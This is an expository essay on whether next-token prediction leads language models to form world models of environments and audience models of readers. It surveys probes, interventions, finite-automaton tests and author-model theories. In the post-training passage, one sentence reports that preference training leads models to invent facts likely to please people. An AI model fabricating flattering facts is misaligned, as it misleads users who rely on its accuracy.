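# Does next-token prediction build world models as well as audience models?

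## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text in the first and largest stage of its training. At each point in a very large body of writing, it assigns probabilities to what comes next. It is given no separate description of what the writing is about. But people write about things and for other people, so a network that predicts their writing well might form internal representations of those things or people. A *world model* is an internal representation of an environment's state and of how actions and events change it. An *audience model* is an internal representation of what readers or listeners know and want and how they will react to a message. A network might acquire both, one, or neither. It might also acquire an *author model*, a representation of the writer's beliefs and goals, including the writer's guess about the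 reader. An author model can be hard to distinguish from either of the others by looking only at the network's behavior.

### Predicting the next token

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network produces raw scores, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, written p(next token | context).

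Training compares this distribution with the token that actually follows, using the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the text continues with "all", the toy model's loss is about 1.18 bits; if it continues with "that", about 3.64. The loss would be zero if the model had put all its probability on the correct word. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the cycle repeats over the whole body of text. The average cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor often couldn't predict the next token with certainty.

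During this stage, the model receives the true next token after each prediction as part of the context for the next one, whatever it guessed, so its guesses never affect its later input. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin).

### What a hidden fact is worth

A *hidden variable* is a fact that shapes a text without appearing in it. Suppose that at some point only two tokens can follow, X and Y, and that the odds depend on such a fact. In one case X has probability 0.9, in the other 0.1, and the two cases are equally common. A model with no trace of the fact can do no better than give each token 0.5, for an average loss of 1 bit. A model that has worked out from earlier clues which case it is in can give 0.9 and 0.1 the right way round, and its average loss is

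−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Knowing the fact therefore saves about 0.53 bits each time. If such a token appears once in every 1,000, the average saving is about 0.0005 bits per token. This average is the hidden variable's *predictive value*, the number of bits of loss per token that a model saves by tracking it.

The calculation is the same whether the fact is that a kettle is on or that a letter's reader already agrees with its writer, because the loss has no term for the kind of fact. The result depends on the data and the objective. If the fact goes one way in 99% of occurrences instead of half, the saving per occurrence drops from 0.53 bits to about 0.025, since a model that always assumes the common case is already nearly right. If writers never mention anything that depends on the kettle, knowing whether it is on has no predictive value, however much it matters in practice.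 And if training scored only the last token of each document, or rewarded some result instead of prediction, the same fact in the same text would have a different value.

Shortcuts also reduce what a model gains by working out the hidden fact. If the style of the writing matches the fact nine times out of ten, a model that uses only the style lowers its loss to 0.68 bits. This achieves 60% of the reduction that knowing the fact would give, so working out the fact itself would lower the loss by only another 0.21 bits.

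Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, analysed a case of this sort and trained small networks on it. Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct; otherwise both were random. No token marked whether a sequence was truthful, but a model could use the first pair to predict whether the second attribute would be correct. With a very large set of attributes, this reduces the loss on the last token by the binary entropy of ρ, which peaks at one bit when half the sequences are truthful. In the main runs ρ was 0.99, which makes the reduction only about 0.08 bits, but the networks still learned to separate true and false sequences internally, though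 more slowly than they memorised individual facts. Truthfulness has some predictive value in natural text as well. In a corpus of annotated news articles, the same researchers found that two event mentions in one article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026), a theoretical preprint, states the principle in general form. Features of the past that leave the next-token probabilities unchanged are irrelevant to the loss. If a model's internal state omits features that do change them, the lowest loss it can reach is higher. These are theorems about the best possible predictor. A real network of limited size may never find a feature that would reduce its loss by a few ten-thousandths of a bit, and it may also keep one that doesn't reduce its loss at all. Ravfogel and colleagues found an example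 of the latter when they made every training sequence truthful, so that tracking truth didn't help prediction. Their simplest network still separated true from false, as a by-product of how it stored facts. When they also let the network learn where to direct its attention, it soon attended only to the current token and lost the information. A feature's predictive value pushes a model towards representing it and is a fairly good guide to what a flexible learner will keep, but it doesn't guarantee what a particular network will represent.

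### Two opposed theses

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known statement of the hopeful view in March 2023. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could ever do more than match human performance, Sutskever answered that to predict a token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that a model has to compress the statistics of text, and that the best way to do so is to capture whatever produces them. He then turned to people, whose behaviour comes from thoughts, feelings and ideas, and held that prediction could recover those too. His thesis therefore covers readers and writers as well as physical objects.

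In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, Ilya Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. He argued that anyone who predicts that name has surely understood the plot.

It is a good example, and it also shows how small the incentive can be. With eight equally likely suspects, predicting the name correctly saves 3 bits, once, in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens, or 0.00003 bits per token. A model could also save part of those 3 bits without following any clues, by using knowledge of authors, such as the fact that crime writers like to make the murderer someone the reader has overlooked.

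The early result that Sutskever mentioned to Huang has the same ambiguity. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* recounts that Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. He discovered that it had learned to tell happy reviews from angry ones, because the two continue differently. The network had picked up a hidden variable because it helped with prediction, but that variable was the reviewer's attitude, which is a fact about the author and only indirectly about the product or anyone reading the review.

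Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), disagreed in September 2025. He told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen." He argued that people have models of the world, but that mimicking people doesn't give a system one. In his view, a learner with a real world model makes a prediction, sees what happens, and corrects itself, whereas language models learn from examples of what somebody did in a given situation.

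Patel objected that next-token prediction is exactly a prediction followed by a correction. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. Teacher forcing lends him some support, since the model's guesses in training don't affect the text it sees next. Sutton also said that a language model doesn't predict how the other person will answer. When Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what a user might say next, Sutton agreed that it would respond, but said this wasn't a substantive prediction because an unexpected answer from the user wouldn't lead the model to change.

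Sutton's objection seems to mix the question of whether a finished model keeps learning from surprises with the question of whether it represents the world or a listener. A printed map represents a place even though it does not update itself. Text also contains more than what one person should say. In a forum thread or the script of a play, the tokens after one speaker's turn are the other speaker's reply, and the loss counts them like any others. In a laboratory report, they may describe what happened when the acid was added. A narrower version of Sutton's objection survives and is, I think, stronger. A text-trained model has access to events only where somebody chose to write them down, and always as the results of other people's actions. Sutskever has moved some way towards this view. In November 2025 he described the training text to Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, as the world "as projected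 by people onto text", and said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

### An asymmetry and its possible causes

*Persuasive skill* is the measured ability to change people's beliefs or choices through messages. *Agentic competence* is the measured ability to complete multi-step tasks in an environment that responds to actions. One hypothesis is that language models' persuasive skill is ahead of their agentic competence. A possible explanation is that predicting human text teaches a model about audiences but not about the world. Both abilities change so fast that a two-year-old comparison cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true. Sutskever expects prediction to produce both world models and audience models, while Sutton expects it to produce neither, so neither thesis implies such a gap.

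If the lead is real, it has at least three possible causes. The *objective* is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, such as cross-entropy loss. The *data* are the sequences the model trains on and what those sequences leave out. *Post-training* is any training after the first large run of next-token prediction.

Limitations that people often blame on the training objective may come from the data instead. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a model can learn quite different things from the same predictive objective, depending on what comes next in the sequence. The model learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, if the next item is the action somebody took, and it learns the environment's dynamics if the next item is what the environment did after an action. Sutton's argument does not separate the two causes. His complaint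 that language models have no goal concerns the objective, while his complaint that they learn from what people did concerns the data. Training on recorded actions and their results could answer the second complaint without changing the objective.

Post-training complicates the question further because it can change the training objective or the data. In the sequence that Jurafsky and Martin describe, developers follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but replaces the data with instructions paired with good responses. In the next stage, preference alignment, people choose the better of two responses, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind through reinforcement learning or a similar method. This makes human approval the target. The New Atlantis notes that, as a side effect, models invent facts likely to please people, and some persuasive skill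 may well come from the same training. Developers also train models to act by rewarding them for solving tasks such as programming problems, and Sutskever suspects that they choose those tasks partly to improve scores on public benchmarks. Because a finished chatbot has been through all of this, its strengths and weaknesses can't show whether the objective or the data produced them. Finding out requires experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

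### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They run the model on many texts for which they already know the variable, record the activations, fit the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to see whether the activations at the second subject already indicated that a sequence was false. They tested these probes on equal numbers of true and false sequences, because a probe that always predicted "true" would have been right 99% of the time on the training mix. High accuracy shows that the variable can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model computed it or uses it. A powerful probe may compute the variable itself, and Ravfogel and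 colleagues warn that truth in natural text is correlated with style, topic and word frequency. A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Hong constructs a perfect next-token predictor whose internal state has a component that a probe could read but the output layer ignores.

An *intervention* tests whether a model uses the information it represents, by changing something deliberately and observing what follows. Researchers find the direction in which activations differ between two values of a variable, often with the help of a probe. They then shift the activations along that direction partway through a run, without changing the text, and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. If a model represents a lamp as lit and relies on this, a shift towards "unlit" should make it predict that people will stumble over the furniture, and should not affect its predictions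 about French grammar. Ravfogel and colleagues review earlier experiments in which shifts along a truth direction nudged models towards truthful completions, but also other work in which models' answers sometimes disagreed with what a probe read from their activations. A large shift can put a network into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works, so careful studies compare the effect with that of equally large shifts in random directions. Researchers can also intervene from outside the network, by changing one sentence about the reader in a prompt, or a single action in a simulated environment, and keeping everything else the same.

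## What counts as a world model

A world model covers both an environment's *state* and its *transitions*, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that the environment moves to state s′ if somebody takes action a in state s. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, count any approximation of these probabilities with bounded error as a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the state and leave the effects of actions to future work. Zhu accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Two people can therefore agree on everything a network computes and still disagree about whether it contains a world model. A comparison with acting needs both state and transitions,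 because a system that represents only the present state cannot work out what an action would do.

Engineers often deliberately build a world model into an agent. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), an early design by Schmidhuber gave the controller a separate module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. A language model has no such module, so any world model it contains must have formed during training on text.

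A lamp with one button illustrates the definition. The lamp starts dark, each press switches it between lit and dark, and waiting changes nothing. A log of its use contains the tokens "press", "wait" and "look", with "look" always followed by the lamp's current state, "lit" or "dark". A network trained on such logs has a world model if it internally represents whether the lamp is lit and flips that representation at each press.

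A store of facts doesn't by itself count as a world model. A network could reproduce the sentence "the button turns the lamp on and off" and still be unable to work out whether the lamp is lit after five presses. Knowing which continuations are legal isn't enough either. "Press", "wait" and "look" can appear at almost any point in the log, whether the lamp is lit or dark, so a network could be right about what may come next at every step except the one after "look" without tracking the lamp.

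The term also covers systems that generate video. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), the company's own classification, separates renderers, which take actions as input and produce observations, from simulators, whose users need the output to be accurate as well as visually plausible. A renderer can draw a convincing lamp in every frame, but if the camera turns to the window and back, a lit lamp may have gone dark unless something in the system kept track of it. According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), transformer-based video models have no explicit model of state. Li and colleagues add that a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model, as they define it, just because its builders call it one.

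### Four tests

The weakest test is whether the state is *recoverable* from the network's activations when it can't be read as easily from the text. Li and colleagues apply this condition when they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. Suppose the text is a log of presses of a lamp's switch, and the lamp is lit after an odd number of presses. No linear function of the tokens can tell odd from even, so if a linear probe can read "lit" from the activations, the network must have computed it. If the log instead recorded a lift going up and down, the floor would be the number of ups minus the number of downs, and a linear probe would succeed on the raw tokens. Similarly, counts of which words occur together in natural text already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding a map of the world inside a language model doesn't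 prove that the model learned it.

A network can encode a state without using it. Suppose some activations hold the odd-or-even count, but after "look" the network simply repeats the last reading in the log, which is usually right because people mostly wait. Flipping the count then doesn't change its prediction, so the state is recoverable but not *used*. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that in most of the chess models it examined, the board states extracted by probes had no causal role in predicting the next move. By contrast, the network that Radford trained on Amazon reviews did use its sentiment neuron. Li and colleagues recount that it wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at one value and positive reviews when they fixed it at another. They count this as a world model of the reviewer's mood, since they define the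 "world" as anything that produced the data, including a person.

A state can also guide predictions after some histories and not others. The network might flip its lamp value at each press and rely on it after "look", but the value might fade during long waits, so that the network always predicts "dark" after thirty waits. The lamp is lit both after a single press and after a press followed by thirty waits, yet the network would predict different readings. It uses its representation, but the representation isn't *coherent across histories*. Researchers can test for coherence by comparing the network's predictions or by examining its hidden states. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, measures how similar a network's hidden states are when different paths with the same goal reach the same position.

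The most demanding test is whether the representation is *usable for choosing actions*. Suppose the people who kept the logs always pressed the button out of habit when they left the room. A network may track the lamp perfectly, but if it only continues logs as those people would, it will also press the button on leaving, even when the lamp is already lit and its instructions are to leave it lit. A short program could fix this by querying the network for the reading after a press and after a wait, then taking the better action. The result therefore depends on the whole system, not just the network.

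Richens and colleagues proved that acting well across many goals requires knowledge of transitions. Their agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and achieves each goal with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An experimenter can offer it either-or goals, record which option it pursues, and from these choices estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

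√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with P = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), goals of 51 steps lower the bound to 0.1. The same researchers proved that an agent which optimises only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Success at long and varied goals is thus evidence of a world model, however the agent was built. Failure is weaker evidence against one, because the agent may have the knowledge but fail to apply it.

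The four tests get harder, but a system can pass a harder one and still fail an easier one. For example, it can behave coherently even if a simple probe can't read anything inside it.

### Recovering a finite automaton

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines coherence precisely for worlds that are *deterministic finite automata*. Such an automaton has finite sets of states and tokens, a starting state, and a rule that assigns exactly one next state to each pair of state and token. Illegal tokens lead to a reject state that no later token can leave. Board games fit this description, and so do street maps, where the tokens are turns.

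For a valid state q, let L(q) be the set of all token sequences that are legal from q onwards. For a history s, let Lₘ(s) be the set of sequences that the model m can generate after s with a probability above zero. The model *recovers* the automaton if

Lₘ(s) = L(q) for every valid state q and every history s that leads to q.

The definition concerns only what the model can generate, so it applies to any sequence model, whatever is inside it. It also requires coherence, in that two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations.

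Vafa and colleagues then proved that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it has exact next-token validity, meaning that after every valid history it gives non-zero probability to all the legal next tokens and to no others. Recovery implies exact next-token validity because single tokens are continuations of length one. The converse holds because the reject state has no exit, so a longer sequence is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal at the point where it occurs. A model with exact next-token validity can therefore generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones.

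In principle, then, perfect next-token prediction is enough to recover such a world, at least if the data contain every legal move. But the proposition holds only for a model that is right after every history, including histories that nobody would ever produce. A model that is right after 99% of histories has not necessarily recovered 99% of the world.

### A predictor that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues show why with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. The board is a vertical grid with 7 columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disk into any column that isn't full, and continue until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a game is a sequence of 7n numbers between 1 and 7.

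Now take a model that gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far. With 1,000 rows, each column can contain from 0 to 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards, or about 10²¹. The share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, about 99.3%, and on all of these any column is a valid move. The model holds none of the roughly 70 bits needed to record which board the game has reached.

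Training would barely penalise this model for most of the game. If the players choose at random among the open columns, a perfect predictor also gives each column a probability of 1/7 until the first one fills up. Until then, both have a loss of log₂ 7, about 2.81 bits per move, and tracking the board doesn't improve predictions. The model's mistakes are rare, but they occur exactly when the state of the board affects which moves are legal.

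### Measuring compression and distinction

A better measure has to test continuations longer than one token. It is based on a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In the smallest automaton that describes a given set of legal sequences, each state corresponds to one class of equivalent histories. So for any two different states, at least one sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be long.

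An empty board with 1,000 rows and the same board with a single disk in column 1 allow the same seven moves, and the same sequences of two or three moves. The shortest sequence that separates them is column 1 played a thousand times in a row, which fits on the empty board but overflows the other at the last move. Vafa and colleagues call the set of sequences that are legal from both states the *Myhill-Nerode interior*. The *Myhill-Nerode boundary* is the set of sequences that are legal from one state but become illegal from the other only at the last token. In their example with much smaller boards, the shortest boundary sequence has 4 moves and the longest has 30, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves lie in the interior. A test on randomly chosen continuations would almost never detect the difference between the boards.

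To measure *compression*, Vafa and colleagues choose a random state and two different histories that lead to it. Because both histories lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty. They have the model generate continuations after one history (30 in their main experiments) and check whether it also accepts each continuation after the other history. The pair fails if the model rejects even one, and the score is the average over many states.

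*Distinction* compares two histories that lead to different states. The true boundary contains sequences that the model should accept after the first history and reject after the second. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model handles correctly. Precision is the share of the model's separations that are real. If the true boundary has ten sequences and the model separates six of them, recall is 0.6. If the model also treats two other sequences as separating the states when they don't, precision is 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

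The uniform Connect-4 model shows why both measures are necessary. It accepts every sequence after every history, so it treats all routes to the same board alike and gets a perfect compression score. But its distinction recall is zero for every pair of boards. Conversely, a model that treats each history as unique could distinguish different boards and still fail on compression.

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so "accepts" has to mean "gives a probability above some threshold". Vafa and colleagues mostly use 1%. The choice of threshold affects the scores. For one of their models of Manhattan taxi routes, lowering it from 10% to one in a million raised the compression score from 0.16 to 0.99 and cut distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. No threshold they tried gave that model high scores on all the measures at once, which is more informative than any single score.

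### Hard cases

A table that lists the legal next moves after every possible history of tic-tac-toe is never wrong. It recovers the automaton by the definition above and scores perfectly on compression and distinction. Li and colleagues use such a table to argue that perfect accuracy doesn't require a model of the game. The table stores each history separately and doesn't represent the position that two histories share. A simple probe therefore can't find that position, and changing one entry alters the answer for only one history. The table is coherent, but because it contains no recoverable state, it isn't a world model in the sense of an internal representation.

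The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports the opposite view. If a table listed a good action for every history and every goal, an experimenter could extract the transition probabilities from it, so the table would contain that information even without a compact representation. The dispute matters less in large worlds, where such tables are impossible. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, there are more possible histories of 25 moves than boards in the entire game. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) makes the same argument about agents in general, and adds that a table can respond to a new input or a new kind of goal only by naive interpolation. Testing a system on cases that a table would have no entry for is therefore a good way to tell whether it uses a table or a model.

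A model may have a correct map that it never uses. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave language models a long random walk over it, written as a list of words. As the walk went on, the models' internal representations of the words became arranged like the grid. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it was placed at the start of their own answer. They often failed when it was placed in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the internal grid was just as accurate.

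Lepori and colleagues also gave models examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The openly available models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2 families, got about 40% right at best on a 4-by-4 grid under this rule. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if it plays no causal role in a response. A map can be inert for one task and guide the answer to another, but a map that is inert for every task passes only the test of recoverability.

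Suppose a model has a city's avenues right and its back streets wrong. Its next-token accuracy on real journeys will barely fall, because few journeys use the back streets. The compression and distinction tests will show the problem, because Vafa and colleagues sample states uniformly, so a quiet corner counts as much as a busy one. Whether it should count as much depends on what the model is for, but some of their taxi models failed once detours forced them off familiar routes. Li and colleagues would call this a *local* world model, one that holds for only some states of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. It is still a world model, provided that whoever calls it one says which part of the world it covers.

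Rare outcomes are a separate weakness. For an optimal agent with goals of 51 steps, the error bound of Richens and colleagues for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. A highly competent agent can therefore have a very inaccurate estimate of how likely a once-in-a-thousand accident is.

### Worlds that are not automata

Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its restriction to finite automata. This limitation is serious for ordinary language, where almost any word can legally follow almost any sentence. For example, nearly the same continuations are possible whether a kettle is boiling or cold, but their probabilities differ. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that the automaton test assumes deterministic continuations, and instead compares the whole distribution of a model's answers across prompts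 that mean the same thing.

Worlds that a model sees only in part need a further change. Zhu describes them with an extra rule, p(o | s), the probability of making observation o when the state is s. If the lamp is behind a closed door and its button works nine times out of ten, the best available prediction after one press is that the lamp is lit with probability 0.9. After two presses, the probability is 0.18. A good predictor has to keep a probability for each possible state, called a *belief*, and update it with every token. The compression test would give the wrong result here if applied unchanged. The lamp may be lit after either history, but a good model should treat the two differently because the evidence justifies different predictions.

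*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Shai and colleagues, looked for beliefs of this kind. They trained transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens. A linear map from the activations recovered the beliefs an ideal observer would hold. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same arrangement of beliefs also appears in recurrent networks, an older design. For the test of choosing actions, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to partly observed worlds and to agents that act partly at random, though the estimates are less accurate for such agents.

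In continuous worlds, two histories almost never lead to exactly the same state, so there may be no pairs on which to measure compression. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues instead give a trained model a small amount of new data and examine how it extrapolates. A model of planetary orbits that had learned Newtonian mechanics, for instance, should extrapolate towards Newton's force vectors. In a simple lattice world, they found that models extrapolated as if two states with the same legal next tokens were the same state.

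All of these methods require an experimenter who already knows the true states or rules. A game program can supply them for every position, but for a novel or a forum thread, somebody has to decide what counts as the state and label it.

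## What counts as an audience model

A museum's membership secretary writes to lapsed members. She dislikes discounts, but she believes they left because of the price, so she offers them 20% off. In fact, most left because the café closed. A network that predicts text could represent three things about this letter. An *author model* represents what the secretary believes and wants. A model of the *intended reader* represents the price-conscious person she imagines. A model of the *actual reader* represents the people who open the envelope and how they react.

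The letter's words depend on the secretary and the reader she imagines, and on the actual readers only as far as she has understood them. The intended reader is part of the author model, because that reader exists only in the secretary's beliefs and may not be a real person. Only a model of the actual reader meets the full definition of an audience model, which includes how people will react to a message.

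The philosopher J. L. Austin, whom *Logic of Montage* (2025) quotes, made a similar distinction between what a speaker does in saying something, such as making an offer, and what the speaker achieves by saying it, such as winning a member back. Understanding comes between the two, and a lapsed member who understands the offer may still throw the letter away. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) uses separate variables for the meaning a speaker intends and the meaning a listener infers, and counts communication as successful when the two match.

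Even the author's meaning may be out of reach. Cheng and Cotterell split the uncertainty that an utterance U leaves about M into two parts, where C is the context:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

Knowing the context would resolve the second part but not the first. Suppose "It's cold in here" is equally likely to mean any of five things, including a complaint and a request to shut the window. The words alone then leave 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and no system that sees only those words can be right more than one time in five, however much text it has trained on. A language model that reads the whole exchange can resolve some of this uncertainty, because earlier conversation is part of the context.

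### The same four tests

By the standard of the previous section, an audience model needs a state and transitions. The state r is what a reader knows, believes and wants. The transitions are the probabilities p(r′ | r, m) that a message m moves the reader from r to a new state r′. There is also a probability p(o | r′) of a visible reaction o, such as a renewal. The tests are again whether the state is recoverable, used, coherent across histories and usable for choosing actions.

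Author models can pass at least some of these tests. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studied messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse. An opening clause showed whether the sender wanted praise or criticism, and the rest of the message was identical. Kwon trained probes on seven phrasings of each wish and tested them on an eighth. The probes were almost always right in all six open models, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. The wish was recoverable, and the models encoded it similarly across different wordings, which is a limited form of coherence. Probes did equally well on two models that had only been pretrained.

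In three of the six models, a probe could read the sender's wish from the activations, but the model did not reliably act on it. One of these, the small model Qwen2.5-3B, respected a wish for praise in only 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Kwon raised the share to 98% by shifting the activations along a direction related to the sender's wish. Kwon found that direction by searching later layers, because a simpler one from the layer where the probe worked best had no such effect.

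Tests for a model of the intended reader have to distinguish that imagined person from the author. A probe that detects "worried about money" in the secretary's letter might be picking up her own worries instead of her reader's. The experimenter needs letters from thrifty writers to rich readers as well as the reverse, and has to change the addressee while keeping the writer the same. The representation is coherent if "Dear pensioner" and a passing reference to the reader's bus pass lead to similar predictions about the rest of the letter. If the model can also adapt its own letter to a newly described addressee, the representation is usable, but only for writing what an author would write to such a person.

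Testing an actual-reader model requires measuring how readers react. A probe should recover what readers believe after reading the letter, including beliefs the secretary never suspected, and changing the model's representation of those beliefs should change the reaction it predicts. To be coherent, the model should make the same prediction for two members who learn of the café's closure from different sources but end up knowing and wanting the same things, though real readers may rarely match so closely. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a theoretical preprint, defines an audience as "a distribution of encounter histories" and argues that text without records of who read what, when and with whom cannot show how particular people will take a phrase. As a small example, *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that when people read aloud, the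 text largely determines which words are prominent, but readers differ in where they put the main accent, and text models do not track these individual differences. To pass the test of action, a system must be able to use its predictions to choose the draft that brings more members back.

### From predicting words to modelling readers

The usual argument that next-token prediction produces audience models has three premises and a conclusion:

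1. Authors choose their words for an effect they expect to have on readers.
2. Knowing what effect the author expects helps to predict the words.
3. Training therefore favours representing that expectation.
4. So the trained predictor has an audience model.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave the most careful version of this reasoning, with a more modest conclusion. He describes a text corpus as the result of three random draws. The first picks a writer with beliefs B and desires D, the second an intention I that depends on them, and the third an utterance U that depends on the intention:

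(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I).

A language model sees only U. But one person usually writes a whole document, and that person's beliefs are mostly consistent, so a model that infers them from the first half can predict the second half better. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of other people mentioned in the text. He also claims that these representations causally affect the models' predictions. The first claim corresponds to the test of recoverability, and the second to the test of use.

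Andreas illustrated them with a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article was a list of ten statements that its author believed, with no label for the author's type. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles. A linear probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token. When he started the network from the average internal state for the first type, 89% of its output was that type's statements.

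This encyclopedia's authors pick statements at random from what they believe, without writing for a reader, and the network still forms an author model. Andreas's evidence from real text is also about authors. It includes the sentiment neuron that Radford found in a model of Amazon reviews, and an experiment in which attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" in the prompt raised a model's share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%.

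Andreas includes readers in his theory. He defines a communicative intention as information that will cause other people to act as the writer desires, and his diagram has an arrow from the utterance to their behaviour. The writer's guess about those people is part of the writer's beliefs (B), so the argument extends to intended readers. Readers' actual responses come after the utterance (U), where the three draws end. If readers began to respond differently while writers kept the same beliefs and desires, the distribution of texts would not change. Andreas doesn't claim that prediction teaches a model how readers respond, and he describes even the evidence about authors as "narrow slices" of belief, desire and intention.

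### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of a great deal of writing, but Andreas himself notes that corpora also contain text written with no particular communicative intention and text generated automatically. Where people do write for a reader, it is hard to say in advance how this affects their words. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, assumed speakers who want to inform a listener without wasting words. In their model, a speaker who believes w and has just said x goes on to say y with probability

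p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y)),

where I is the information that y would add for the listener, c is the cost of saying it and α sets how much the information counts. After "I have two cats", such a speaker will rarely add "I have a cat", because the listener already knows. Merrill and colleagues proved that anyone with a perfect predictor of these speakers' text could calculate from its probabilities whether one sentence entails another. Assumptions about a listener can thus leave a recoverable trace in text. But this listener is one the speaker supposes, and the proof doesn't require anybody to be listening.

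In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the calculation on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance on several standard datasets, but mostly with the sign reversed, because entailed sentences were more likely to come next than the theory predicted. In samples of books, news and reviews, between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas the researchers expected at most about 0.001% from speakers who avoid redundancy. People repeat themselves, partly to explain. That may well be for the reader's benefit, so the result doesn't refute the premise that authors write with readers in mind, but a plausible theory of how authors picture readers predicted the wrong direction for the effect.

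Genre is a problem for the second premise. Suppose 60% of sales letters contain a money-back guarantee. If writers include it in 90% of letters to readers they think are wary and 30% of letters to the rest, with equal numbers of each, then knowing whether the writer expects a wary reader reduces uncertainty about whether the guarantee appears by about 0.3 bits. If writers instead copy it from a template that 60% of firms use, knowing what they expect doesn't help, and a model only needs to recognise the template. The convention may exist because wary readers once responded to it, but a model can learn the convention without representing wariness. The relevant measure is how much the imagined reader adds to the prediction once the model knows the genre and the preceding text.

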